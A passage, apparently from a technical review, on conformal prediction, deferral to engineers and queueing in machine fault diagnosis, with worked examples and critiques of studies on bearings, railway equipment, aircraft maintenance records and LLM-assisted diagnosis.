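1. Run the network on each calibration case. The score is one minus the probability that the network gave to the true fault.
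2. Choose the error rate $\alpha$, the share of lists that may miss the true fault. With $n$ calibration cases, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. This is the cutoff $\hat{q}$.
3. For a new case, keep every fault $y$ whose own score is within the cutoff:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p_y(x) \le \hat{q} \,\}$$

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 5 percent, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. If that score is 0.85, every fault with a probability of at least 0.15 stays on the list. Suppose the network gives a new window probabilities of 0.62 for an outer-race fault, 0.30 for a ball fault, 0.05 for an inner-race fault and 0.03 for healthy. The engineer receives two candidates, outer race and ball.

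If the new window comes from the same source as the 99 calibration windows, the score of its true fault is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the true fault is on the list. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but a poor network will need longer lists to reach the same rate.

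Another common score, used in adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities from the most probable fault down to the true one. If the window above had a ball fault, this score would be 0.62 + 0.30 = 0.92. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the simpler score gives the shortest lists on average but tends to miss the true fault too often in hard groups of cases.

### One candidate, several or none

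Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, act on every list with one entry and refer all other cases to a person. In a plant, the contents of the list can also guide what happens next:

- **One candidate.** The system accepts the diagnosis, and a planner schedules the repair.
- **Several candidates.** Unless the repair is the same for all of them, the engineer looks for evidence that separates them, such as the impact rate for a ball fault and an outer-race fault. If the list contains both "healthy" and a fault, a longer recording may show whether the machine is damaged at all.
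- **No candidates.** The engineer checks the sensor and considers faults that the network was never trained on.

An empty list can be a misleading sign of a new fault. With four classes, the largest probability is always at least 0.25, so a cutoff of 0.85, which keeps faults with a probability of at least 0.15, can never produce an empty list. A more accurate network might have a cutoff of 0.30, which keeps only faults with a probability of at least 0.70. The window above would then have an empty list, even though the network is only undecided between two known faults. A new fault that the network confidently mislabels would get a list containing only the wrong fault.

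The score determines what an empty list means. In one experiment, *Classification with Reject Option* scores each label by the distance from the case to the nearest example with that label. With this score, an empty list means that the case is unlike every known class.

A list also doesn't show how credible each entry is, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. In the example, the network assigns an outer-race fault twice the probability of a ball fault, but the list doesn't show this difference. Showing calibrated probabilities beside the entries would restore this information.

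There is some evidence that the lists help people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee. However, *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal lists with labels from several experts for each image, and found that the lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

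### What the guarantee covers

The inclusion rate is the share of lists that contain the true fault. Papers on conformal prediction call it "coverage", but it is not the share of cases decided without an engineer. Conformal prediction guarantees an average inclusion rate of at least $1-\alpha$, provided that new cases resemble the calibration cases.

The guarantee holds on average over easy and hard cases and over possible calibration sets, but a plant has only one calibration set. Under Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, 99 calibration cases and a 95 percent target usually give a long-run inclusion rate between about 90 and 98 percent. They suggest using about 1,000 cases. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers occasionally misread the guarantee as applying to each case.

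The guarantee no longer holds when operating conditions change, unless the calibration cases reflect the change. It also doesn't cover new faults, which can never appear on a list. Bellotti and Zhao add that a coding error can invalidate it, so engineers should still measure the inclusion rate on labelled cases.

Lists with one entry can be wrong more often than $\alpha$. With only two classes, healthy and faulty, an empty list always misses the truth and a list of both always includes it. All other misses must be in the one-item lists. *Classification with Reject Option* therefore gives their error rate as

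$$\frac{\alpha - \text{share of empty lists}}{\text{share of one-item lists}}$$

Suppose there are two classes, $\alpha$ is 5 percent, and 1,000 windows produce 10 empty lists, 400 one-item lists and 590 two-item lists. About 50 lists should omit the true class. Ten of these are empty, so about 40 of the 400 one-item lists are wrong, or 10 percent. A plant that accepts every one-item list would have twice the 5 percent error rate it might have expected. With more than two classes, longer lists can also omit the true class, so the formula gives an upper limit. Engineers can estimate this limit without labels by counting the lists of each length.

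The inclusion rate can also differ greatly between faults. If 950 of 1,000 windows are healthy and 50 have a ball fault, a system can reach 95 percent by listing "healthy" for every healthy window and never listing "ball fault" for the rest. Singh and colleagues found an almost equally extreme case in 76,000 records from Scania trucks, 1.7 percent of which involved a failure of the air pressure system. With a target of 90 percent, the lists included "failure" for only 0.8 percent of the true failures. Some of the missed failures may still have reached a technician, because an empty list also leads to a referral.

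### A separate cutoff for each fault

Class-by-class calibration corrects this imbalance. The software sorts the calibration scores of each fault separately, and each fault gets its own cutoff. For the window in the earlier example, the result might be:

| Fault | Probability | Score | Cutoff for this fault | On the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer race | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Ball | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Yes |
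| Inner race | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Healthy | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.50 | No |

The inner-race fault is now on the list because this network often gives true inner-race faults a low probability.

The guarantee then holds for each fault. With an error rate of 5 percent, at most 5 percent of windows with a ball fault should get a list that contains only "healthy". *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) uses the same reasoning to limit how many non-compliant face photographs a system passes as compliant. The share of lists containing only "healthy" that are right also depends on how common faults are, so it may not be 95 percent.

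In the truck data, separate cutoffs raised the inclusion rate for failures from 0.8 to 89.8 percent, but they also led to more referrals. Across 15 datasets from different fields, Singh and colleagues found that separate cutoffs raised the average inclusion rate for the rarer class from 30.5 to 92.2 percent and the average share of cases without a one-item list from 12.5 to 38.3 percent.

Separate cutoffs also need more data. According to *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026), a class with fewer than $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases gets no usable cutoff, so it goes on every list. The minimum is 19 cases per fault at an error rate of 5 percent and 99 at 1 percent. Ten faults at 1 percent need at least 990 calibration cases. Many overlapping windows from a few recordings are a poor substitute for these. Faults with similar scores can share a cutoff, but a shared cutoff doesn't guarantee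 the error rate for each fault in the group.

Setting cutoffs without calibration cases would help with rare faults, but the evidence that this works is weak. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) predicts a class's cutoff from its other properties. It found an improvement on common classes after deleting their calibration data, but the improvement disappeared when the test imitated the irregularities of truly rare classes in a set of plant photographs.

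A designer who mainly wants fewer referrals can change the score instead. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a score that favours one-item lists. It often reduced the share of lists without exactly one item by about 20 percent, while making lists only slightly longer on average.

### Track circuits

A track circuit sends an electrical signal through the rails and detects a train when its wheels interrupt the signal. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (Mukherjee, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the rail manufacturer Alstom, describes a neural network trained to recognise ten kinds of failure, including broken rails and worn electrical contacts. The network was meant to identify each failure while the signal still looked almost normal.

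The data came from ten laboratory recordings, one for each failure. The team cut thousands of overlapping windows from them, and the network diagnosed about 99.3 percent of the test windows correctly. The team then applied conformal prediction with an error rate of 1 percent. The lists averaged 1.06 entries, and Mukherjee and colleagues report that they included the correct failure often enough for all ten failures. The design gives maintenance staff a list of likely failures at 99 percent confidence, and an empty list signals an unknown anomaly.

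The network's single best diagnosis was right more than 99 percent of the time, so the lists added little on average. They could still help with failures that the network confuses more often, or with failures in their earliest stages.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe a one-item list as 99 percent likely to be right. This doesn't follow from the guarantee, but it is nearly true on average here. If no list was empty, at least 94 percent of the lists had one entry. By the formula above, the error rate of one-item lists is then at most 0.01 / 0.94, or about 1.1 percent.

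A short average list can also hide failures on hard cases. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) tested a standard method on scans of organs. The method met its overall target, but it listed two or more candidates for only 10 of 17,778 images, and its inclusion rate fell sharply on ambiguous ones. A version tuned for difficult cases raised the rate on these to at least 90 percent, with an average of 1.09 entries per list. The track-circuit average of 1.06 therefore doesn't show whether the lists get longer for hard cases. Measuring the inclusion rate separately for early and late stages of each failure would be a better test.

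Each failure was recorded once, so the results show how the system handles more windows from the same ten experiments. They are weak evidence of how it would perform on another track section, where the signal and the failure may develop differently. The team assumed that a failure produced over minutes in the laboratory resembles one that develops over months on a railway, and says the rate of development needs to be validated in the field.

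### Point machines

A point machine moves the rails that direct a train from one track to another. In another Alstom study, *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning*, Ci, Di Santi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise faults from the power a machine draws during each movement. The faults were obstacles, friction, power-supply problems and misaligned parts.

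| Machine type | Source | Machines | Days | Movements | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ | Test bench | 1 | 9 | 1,110 | Yes |
| MJ | Metro | 28 | 121 | 58,407 | No |
| P80 | Test bench | 1 | 8 | 1,133 | Yes |
| EbiSwitch | Rapid rail | 17 | 60 | 13,119 | No |

The team kept a fifth of the labelled movements for testing and used half of those, roughly 110 for each type, for calibration. They used adaptive prediction sets with an error rate of 5 percent. If the calibration half had the same mix of faults as the full MJ data, it contained only 12 or 13 power-supply faults, too few for a separate cutoff.

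The example display for maintenance staff shows the type of anomaly, a confidence level and the raw signal. Staff can check the diagnosis against the raw signal, but the confidence level is easy to misread. Ci and colleagues correctly explain that 95 percent is how often the lists contain the true fault over many predictions. But their practical advice uses the example of a system that assigns 60 percent to friction and 40 percent to the power supply. A conformal list at a fixed error rate doesn't give each fault a percentage, and its guarantee doesn't apply to such percentages.

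Ci and colleagues don't report how long the lists are or how often they include the true fault, so the benefit of the conformal step is unknown. The field results concern only the classifier. Experts confirmed all 178 faults it found in the metro data and all 21 in the EbiSwitch data, which is good evidence that it raises few false alarms. The unflagged movements had no labels, so the number of missed faults is unknown. Calibration relied on the test-bench movements, so the 5 percent error rate may not hold on a working railway.

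### Significance tests for bearing faults

Mei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, describe the same kind of list in terms of p-values. For each possible label $y$, they count how many of the $n$ calibration scores $s_i$ are higher than the new window's score $s(x,y)$:

$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{\,i : s_i > s(x,y)\,\}}{n+1}$$

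A label stays on the list if its p-value is above $\alpha$. Suppose 12 of 99 calibration scores are higher than the score for "ball fault" and one is higher than the score for "inner-race fault". The p-values are 0.13 and 0.02, so an error rate of 5 percent removes the inner-race fault from the list but keeps the ball fault. Apart from ties, this gives the same list as the cutoff.

They tested five networks on the Case Western bearings and a dataset from Southeast University in China, using the four standard bearing classes. Each network trained on one dataset and then diagnosed windows from the other. Accuracy was only 24 to 36 percent, and guessing would give about 25 percent. The lists still included the correct class at the target rates.

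The lists met the target because the team calibrated them on labelled windows from the second dataset. A plant would need labelled windows from its new machine to do the same. The lists were also nearly useless, because at an error rate of 10 percent they contained 3.0 to 3.8 of the four labels on average. Lists of randomly chosen labels would include the correct one 90 percent of the time with an average of 3.6 labels, and three of the ten combinations of network and dataset needed longer lists than that.

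Mei and colleagues also claim that their method limits false alarms to $\alpha$, but their decision rule doesn't support this. The system reports a fault whenever any fault label is on the list. A healthy window with the list "healthy, ball fault" therefore causes a false alarm, even though the list contains the right answer. With lists of three or four labels, most healthy windows would cause false alarms.

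A sound rule would raise an alarm only when "healthy" is absent from the list, using a cutoff calibrated on healthy windows alone. That would limit the false-alarm rate to $\alpha$ on average. But with networks this inaccurate, "healthy" would probably stay on the list for most damaged bearings, and the system would miss them.

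## Sharing deferred cases among engineers with limited time

Jalayer and colleagues' mixed ensemble flagged 10.3 percent of familiar windows under one threshold and 1.8 percent under the other. Suppose a company monitors 400 machines and its system diagnoses each one every hour, which makes 9,600 diagnoses a day. If each review takes 15 minutes, deferring 10.3 percent of the diagnoses creates about 247 hours of work a day, enough for 31 engineers on eight-hour shifts. Deferring 1.8 percent creates about 43 hours, enough for five or six engineers.

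Very little of that time goes to new faults. If one case in 1,000 is a new fault, about ten arrive each day, and the same ensemble's detection rates give these results:

| | Interquartile rule | F1 rule |
|---|---|---|
| New-fault cases deferred per day | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Familiar cases deferred per day | 988 | 173 |
| New faults as a share of deferred cases (%) | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Review hours per new fault found | 27 | 5 |

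Only about 1 percent of the cases deferred under the first rule are new faults, compared with about 5 percent under the second. Some of the other reviews will correct a wrong diagnosis of a known fault, but few companies could employ enough engineers to review every case the first rule defers.

### From flags to cases

The easiest way to save engineers' time is to group related flags. If a damaged bearing triggers a flag every hour for a day, the engineer should receive one case instead of 24. Software can merge all the flags from one machine until that machine has gone, say, a day without a new one. It can also merge flags from several machines that begin together, for example after a technician replaces a batch of sensors. Suppose 40 machines account for 800 of the 989 flags in a day, and the other 189 each come from a different machine. Merging by machine leaves 229 cases, or 57 hours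 of work, if a merged case takes no longer to review than a single flag.

A designer can also wait for a second flag before opening a case. If false flags were independent, two in a row would occur in about 1.1 percent of diagnoses, compared with 10.3 percent for a single false flag, and the ensemble would still flag a new fault twice in a row 95 percent of the time. The actual reduction will be smaller because an unusual load can last for hours and cause repeated false flags. Waiting also delays every case by an hour, which matters for faults that develop quickly.

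Engineers then need an order in which to review the cases. Ranking by uncertainty ignores what an error would cost and how long the review takes. The next table assumes that the engineer gets 2 percent of cases wrong, so the loss a review avoids, on average, is the cost of an error multiplied by the difference between the model's chance of error and 2 percent.

| Machine | Chance that the diagnosis is wrong (%) | Cost of an error | Review time (minutes) | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per hour |
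|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 40 | 1,000 | 30 | 380 | 760 |
| Pump | 20 | 5,000 | 10 | 900 | 5,400 |
| Gearbox | 5 | 50,000 | 45 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

An engineer with one hour who starts with the most uncertain diagnosis will review the fan and the pump, and avoid an expected loss of 1,280. If the engineer starts with the case that avoids the most expected loss per hour of review, they will review the pump and the gearbox, and avoid 2,400. A case should still move to the front if the machine might fail before the next shift.

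### When the queue is full

Singh and colleagues treat the reviewers as a queue. If the system makes $\lambda$ diagnoses an hour and defers a share $r$ of them, and $k$ engineers each review $\mu$ cases an hour, the backlog grows without limit unless

$$\lambda\, r < k\,\mu$$

In the example without grouping, $\lambda$ is 400 and $\mu$ is 4. Deferring 1.8 percent of cases sends 7.2 an hour to the engineers, so two engineers on duty at all times can just keep up. Deferring 10.3 percent sends 41.2 an hour, which requires at least 11 engineers on duty.

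Cases still wait a long time when engineers have only just enough time to review them all. If cases arrive at random and review times vary at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 64 minutes with two engineers and about 4 minutes with three. Real cases often arrive in bursts, which makes the waits longer.

These waits raise the cost of a review. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) criticises earlier research for assigning a fixed cost to each question put to a human, and *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that this cost should rise with congestion, because time spent on one case delays every case behind it. In the earlier example with an error cost of 5,000, deferral was worthwhile when the chance of error exceeded 6 percent. If delays in a busy queue add 300 to the cost of each review, that threshold rises to 12 percent.

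Singh and colleagues propose a similar adjustment for prediction sets. When reviews exceed the budget, the system raises the allowed error rate $\alpha$, which shortens the lists and usually produces more one-item lists that need no review. But if deferrals rose because operating conditions changed, the system will accept more diagnoses without review just as they become less reliable. A company should therefore rule out a shared cause of the deferrals before raising the threshold or $\alpha$.

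Cases that don't fit in the queue need a fallback. For a cheap fan, the company might accept the diagnosis and mark it as unreviewed. For a large gearbox, it might reduce the load until an engineer is free, or go straight to an inspection. The company should record diagnoses that passed the threshold separately from those that nobody had time to review, or the error rate on accepted cases will combine both groups.

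### Comparing the model with the engineer

The calculations so far give the engineer the same error rate on every case. Learning to defer replaces this constant with an estimate for each case, because an engineer may be much better than the model at some diagnoses and no better at others. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the best rule for a model that is already trained. If all errors cost the same, the system should defer case $x$ when

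$$q_{\text{model}}(x) - q_{\text{engineer}}(x) \ge c$$

where each $q$ is a probability of error and $c$ is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error.

Suppose $c$ is 0.04, as in the earlier example, and two windows await a decision:

- **Noisy window.** The model has a 55 percent chance of being right. The engineer would study the same noisy recording and has a 60 percent chance.
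- **Possible ball fault.** The model has an 80 percent chance of being right. The engineer can check the impact rate and the machine's repair history, and has a 97 percent chance.

The noisy window is more uncertain, but a review raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by only 5 percentage points, compared with 17 for the possible ball fault. After subtracting the cost of the review, the expected savings are 50 for the noisy window and 650 for the possible ball fault, so an engineer with time for only one should review the possible ball fault. For the noisy window, a new recording may be more useful than a review.

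One way to learn such a rule is to give the network an extra output for deferral. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe a standard version. For a training case with true class $y$ and engineer's answer $m$, the training minimises

$$-\log p_y - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

where the probabilities of all the classes and the deferral output add up to one. The first term rewards a correct diagnosis. The second rewards deferral, but only on cases that the engineer diagnosed correctly. In use, the system defers when the deferral output is the largest.

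A plant that has already validated its diagnostic model can leave it unchanged and train a separate deferral rule. Soen and colleagues' method produces a deferral score, so operators can change the share of deferred cases by moving a threshold, without retraining.

Either approach needs three things for each training case: the sensor data, the machine's true condition and the diagnosis the engineer gave before learning the true condition. Ordinary maintenance records rarely contain all three. Often the engineer's diagnosis is itself recorded as the true condition, which would make the engineer look infallible. Records of deferred cases also don't show how engineers perform on cases the model usually keeps, so engineers must diagnose some of those too.

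Collecting enough answers to estimate each engineer's accuracy takes a lot of time. If an engineer diagnoses 90 of 100 ball-fault windows correctly, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 83 to 94 percent. Getting that precision for five engineers on four conditions takes 2,000 reviews, or 500 hours at 15 minutes each. A small plant may do better with one error rate for each engineer on each broad type of fault than with a learned estimate for every case.

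In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) extend the rule to an engineer who can take only a fixed share of cases. They prove that the best policy sends the cases where the engineer's advantage over the model is largest. In effect, the limit sets a minimum advantage that a case must exceed to go to the engineer.

The system uses a counter to set the penalty for sending a case to the engineer. If the engineer's share is 10 percent, the counter rises by 0.9 with each case sent and falls by 0.1 with each case kept, but never below zero. In the main experiments, the system subtracted half the counter from the engineer's estimated accuracy, so each referral made the next harder to justify. The system keeps a similar counter for the model's share.

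Wu and colleagues tested the method on bank-customer records, exam questions, tissue images and noisy photographs, but not on industrial data. It made fewer errors than assigning the same share of cases at random. Random assignment is a weak baseline, so this result doesn't show how much the method improves on deferring the most uncertain cases. On the bank records, deciding on 100 cases at a time worked slightly better than deciding one by one, because the system could compare them. A plant with hourly diagnoses could decide on each hour's cases together.

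### Choosing among several engineers

With several engineers, the system compares the expected cost of each option, including the model's own diagnosis. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, also let the system choose what extra information to buy for the person it selects. For a possible bearing fault, the extra information could be an endoscope image. In this invented example, a wrong diagnosis costs 5,000:

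| Option | Fees | Chance of error (%) | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 15 | 750 |
| Shift technician | 100 | 12 | 700 |
| Bearing specialist | 400 | 2 | 500 |
| Technician with image | 250 | 3 | 400 |
| Specialist with image | 550 | 1 | 600 |

The specialist is the best choice without the image, but giving the technician the image is cheaper overall and frees the specialist for another case. A system that chose the person before the information would miss this option.

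These error rates are hard to learn when most records lack the image. Montreuil and colleagues' method uses one person's answers without extra information as a reference, because these are available for every record. It estimates how often each option fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If an option fails 10 percent of the time in the first case and 60 percent in the second, and the reference is wrong on 20 percent of cases, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 percent. On a fact-checking task and a task with costly personal attributes, the version trained with complete information had the lowest average loss at every fee tested. Neither task used industrial data.

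The choice of training loss also affects which expert gets each case. A computer can't directly minimise the number of wrong assignments, because this number changes in jumps, so designers substitute a smooth formula. A poor substitute can favour the wrong expert even with unlimited data. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) derive substitutes for several experts that avoid this failure in one case. If the chosen type of model can represent a perfect assignment rule, minimising the substitute will find such a rule. A plant can't use this mathematical guarantee to work out how many answers it needs from its engineers.

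Standard training requires every expert's answer on every example. With five engineers and 2,000 training cases, that is 10,000 reviews, or 2,500 hours. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one expert about each example, which would cap the work at 500 hours. Their method picks an expert at random and is more likely to request that expert's answer if the assignment rules that still fit the data disagree about the case. Answers that were less likely to be collected count for more in training, which keeps the average unbiased. For example, if an engineer is picked with a probability of one in five and then asked half the time, their answer gets a weight of 10.

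In experiments by DeSalvo and colleagues, this approach matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40 percent as many expert queries, though none of the experiments used industrial data. Their analysis of the savings assumes that at least one expert is right on every case, which may not hold for a new fault that nobody at the plant has seen.

### When an engineer's skill changes

An engineer's accuracy can fall during a long shift and rise with experience. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore train the deferral rule on sequences of cases, so it can learn how an expert's accuracy changes over a session and adjust to their recent results.

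The tests used small photographs and simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. The method raised the combined system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points compared with a rule that ignored time. Withholding all feedback on the experts' answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from the regular pattern over time. A plant might get much of this benefit from a simple rule that sends engineers fewer cases late in a shift.

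The gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' real answers, but with only 200 answers each, the smallest gain could have been due to chance. The method also did better on chest X-rays, where the average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836 for one group of patients. That experiment used a simulated radiologist, and Mou and colleagues exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart, so it probably overstates the benefit.

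Deferring cases to engineers can tire them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates experts who improve as they warm up, then decline as their workload builds. Only the cases they receive add to that workload, so sending an engineer a borderline case now can make them less accurate on a more important one later. The simulation leaves out short-term recovery, so it can't show how much a break would help.

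The system can update its estimate of an engineer's performance only from the cases it defers to them. If it stops sending someone cases after a run of mistakes, it can't detect when their performance has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to that person to check. They also warn that employers could use records of each expert's mistakes to monitor staff, and recommend using those records only for deferral decisions.

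The same gap affects estimates of the model's reliability. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that doesn't know at first how often each confidence level is right and learns this only from deferred cases, after they have waited in the queue. Its algorithm accounts for both the queue and the uncertainty in these estimates. If no confidence level is too close to the point where deferral becomes worthwhile, the algorithm's regret, its extra loss compared with a rule that knows the true reliabilities from the start, grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. This is a theoretical bound for systems built on language models, not a result from a factory.

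### Tagging aircraft maintenance records

The clearest industrial example of dividing work between a model and experts involves text rather than sensor signals. Aircraft maintenance staff describe each problem and repair in writing, then choose a tag for it from a standard list, such as "landing gear". In *Mixed Initiative Approach for Reliable Tagging of Maintenance Records with Machine Learning* (2022), Iyer, Virani and colleagues at GE Research trained a small language model to assign these tags, using real aviation records.

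To decide whether to accept the model's predicted tag for a new record, the system finds the three training records closest to it at two points inside the network. If all of these have the predicted tag, the system accepts it. Otherwise, a person tags the record. Requiring ten neighbours to agree makes the system accept fewer tags but raises the accuracy of those it accepts.

| Model | Accuracy on all records (%) | Records tagged automatically (%) | Accuracy on those records (%) |
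|---|---|---|---|
| Language model left as it was, only the final layers trained | 80 | 51 | 97 |
| Whole model trained on maintenance records | 94 | 83 | 98 |

No person tagged the deferred records in the experiment. Iyer and colleagues assumed that a human would be 90 percent accurate on them. The first system would then have an overall accuracy of almost 94 percent, and the second about 97 percent, compared with 94 percent for the model alone. The 90 percent figure may be too high for deferred records, but the second model's own accuracy on them was only about 75 percent, so deferring them helps as long as people do better than that.

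The labels are a more serious limitation. Iyer and colleagues treated the tags that staff originally assigned as correct, but estimate that manual tagging is only about 90 percent accurate. The 97 and 98 percent figures therefore measure agreement with past tags, including any consistent mistakes in them.

How much work the model saves also depends on which records it receives. Iyer and colleagues estimate that a fleet of 300 aircraft produces over 1,000 records a day. Their test included only the eight most common of 454 tags, which cover about 40 percent of the records. The second model handled 83 percent of the test records and left the rest to people. If people also tagged all the records outside the eight tags, the model would handle about a third of the total. A working system would also have to recognise those records, which the experiment didn't test.

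### Asking a language model first

A language model could settle some doubtful cases before they reach an engineer. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025) proposes this for rotating machinery. A simple statistical classifier makes the first diagnosis from features of the vibration signal. A language model that can read images then makes its own diagnosis from the features, four kinds of chart and the classifier's diagnosis. Its confidence is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer.

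The system combines the two as follows:

- If they agree and the higher confidence reaches a set limit, it accepts the diagnosis.
- If they disagree, it accepts the language model's answer only if that answer's confidence reaches the limit and exceeds the classifier's by a set margin.
- In all other cases, it sends the case for manual review or collects more data.

For example, with a limit of 0.70 and a margin of 0.20, a language model's answer with a confidence of 0.85 would replace a classifier's answer with a confidence of 0.47. If the classifier's confidence were 0.75, the case would go to an engineer. When the two disagree, the classifier's answer is never chosen automatically, however high its confidence. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between two independent diagnoses, because the language model has already received the classifier's answer.

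Wu reports an accuracy of 95.7 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for the first classifier alone and 79.3 percent for a convolutional network. These results call for caution because the test set had only about 210 cases, no engineers took part, and Wu describes the data both as simulated and as coming from a real industrial environment. Wu also doesn't report how many cases the system sent for review, so it is unclear whether the 95.7 percent covers all cases or only the accepted ones.

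The paper's figures for deferral also conflict. It reports the average risk and the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. By its own definitions these must add up to 1, but for the full system they are 0.098 and 0.992. An average risk of 9.8 percent would be more than twice the 4.3 percent error rate on the whole test set, so the confidence scores would have ranked cases worse than chance. These results therefore can't show that the system sends the right cases to engineers.

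Kim (2026) tested the general idea more carefully in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, using seven newer language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model diagnosed 150 simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, first alone and then with the answer from a conventional classifier trained for the task.

| Source of the diagnosis | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
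| Language model alone | 64.7 |
| Language model given the classifier's answer | 77.4 |
| Classifier alone | 83.3 |
| Perfect choice between the two separate answers | 92.8 |

The classifier's answer helped the language models, but the plant would have done better to use the classifier alone. The main problem was that the language models often did not use the classifier's correct answers. The final answer was wrong in 140 of the 295 cases where only the classifier was right. The classifier's answer led to an error in 15 of the 99 cases where only the language model was right.

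Prompting the language models to weigh both sources without automatically deferring to either didn't improve accuracy, which was 76.1 percent. Adding a reminder of their own first answer reduced it to 72.2 percent. The original prompt may have contributed to the problem because it stated that the classifier's answer was not physical evidence. The models also differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97 percent of the classifier's useful corrections but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the classifier was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, which was as accurate alone as the classifier, kept all of its own correct answers and accepted none of the corrections.

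Results on three sets of real bearing recordings from test rigs were no more encouraging. Two of the sets gave 22 comparisons with enough data to judge. The combination was clearly better than the stronger source in one, clearly worse in three, and not clearly different in the other 18. On the third set, the Case Western recordings, all 28 combinations scored below the stronger source, but the classifiers made too few errors for a firm conclusion.

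A company could instead use the language model only for a second opinion and send an engineer the cases where it disagrees with the classifier. Kim didn't test this, but the counts from the chemical plant allow a rough estimate. Across the seven models, engineers would receive at least 394 of the 1,050 cases, or 38 percent. These would include 99 of the classifier's 175 errors, or 57 percent. That is better than deferring the same number of cases at random, which would catch about 66 errors, but it is a lot of work for the number of errors found.

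*Agentic4PDM* (2026) describes another way to limit the language model's role. One component proposes a diagnosis or a further measurement, while a separate host program controls which measurements may run and how their results may affect the decision. Kim recommends comparing any such combined system with its strongest part alone. A plant would check whether the language model reduces errors or engineers' hours compared with sending the classifier's uncertain cases straight to an engineer.

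## How an engineer examines a deferred case

An engineer can use information that the network never received, such as a longer recording, the machine's history and the bearing's dimensions, and can inspect the bearing itself if necessary. In the earlier example, the network gave a window a probability of 0.50 for an inner-race fault and 0.47 for an outer-race fault. Suppose that window came from a bearing in a motor whose shaft turns at 1,797 revolutions per minute, or 29.95 times a second.

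### The sensor and the machine's history

The engineer first checks the raw signal for signs of a bad recording, such as faint noise from a disconnected sensor or peaks cut off at the same height by an overloaded accelerometer. If a second sensor on the machine shows the same change, the machine probably caused it. The engineer also confirms the shaft speed, because later calculations depend on it.

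People may be better than software at this step. SymphonyAI (2021), which sells diagnostic software, tested its rule-based system and three vibration analysts on data from 332 machines. Bad data caused most of the system's errors. The analysts were slightly better at identifying why the data was bad, for example because of an overloaded accelerometer or an incorrect machine speed.

One clean recording does not prove that the sensor is sound. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), which uses maintenance notes from industry, warns that a cable or sensor may fail only occasionally. Finding a bad cable also doesn't rule out a slowly developing bearing fault in the same machine.

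The engineer then compares the recording with earlier ones from the same machine. According to Brüel & Kjær's *Detecting faulty rolling-element bearings*, regularly comparing vibration spectra gives the earliest warning of a bearing fault, which appears as a rise in a high-frequency band. A gradual rise over several weeks suggests damage, while a jump on the day a technician replaced the sensor suggests a measurement problem.

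The comparison needs measurements taken at similar speeds and loads, with similar instruments. Erbessd Instruments' *Vibration analyzer equipment used in condition monitoring and predictive maintenance* gives the example of a strong vibration at 6,200 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. An instrument that takes 12,000 samples a second can record it as 5,800 Hz, because it can't represent frequencies above 6,000 Hz correctly. An engineer could therefore mistake a change of instrument for a change in the machine.

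Suppose the sensor in the example works and the high-frequency vibration has risen for three weeks while speed and load stayed the same. The bearing is probably deteriorating, but the engineer still doesn't know which race is damaged.

### Bearing fault frequencies

The timing of the impacts can identify the damaged part. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, give the formula for the outer race, and the inner-race formula differs only in one sign:

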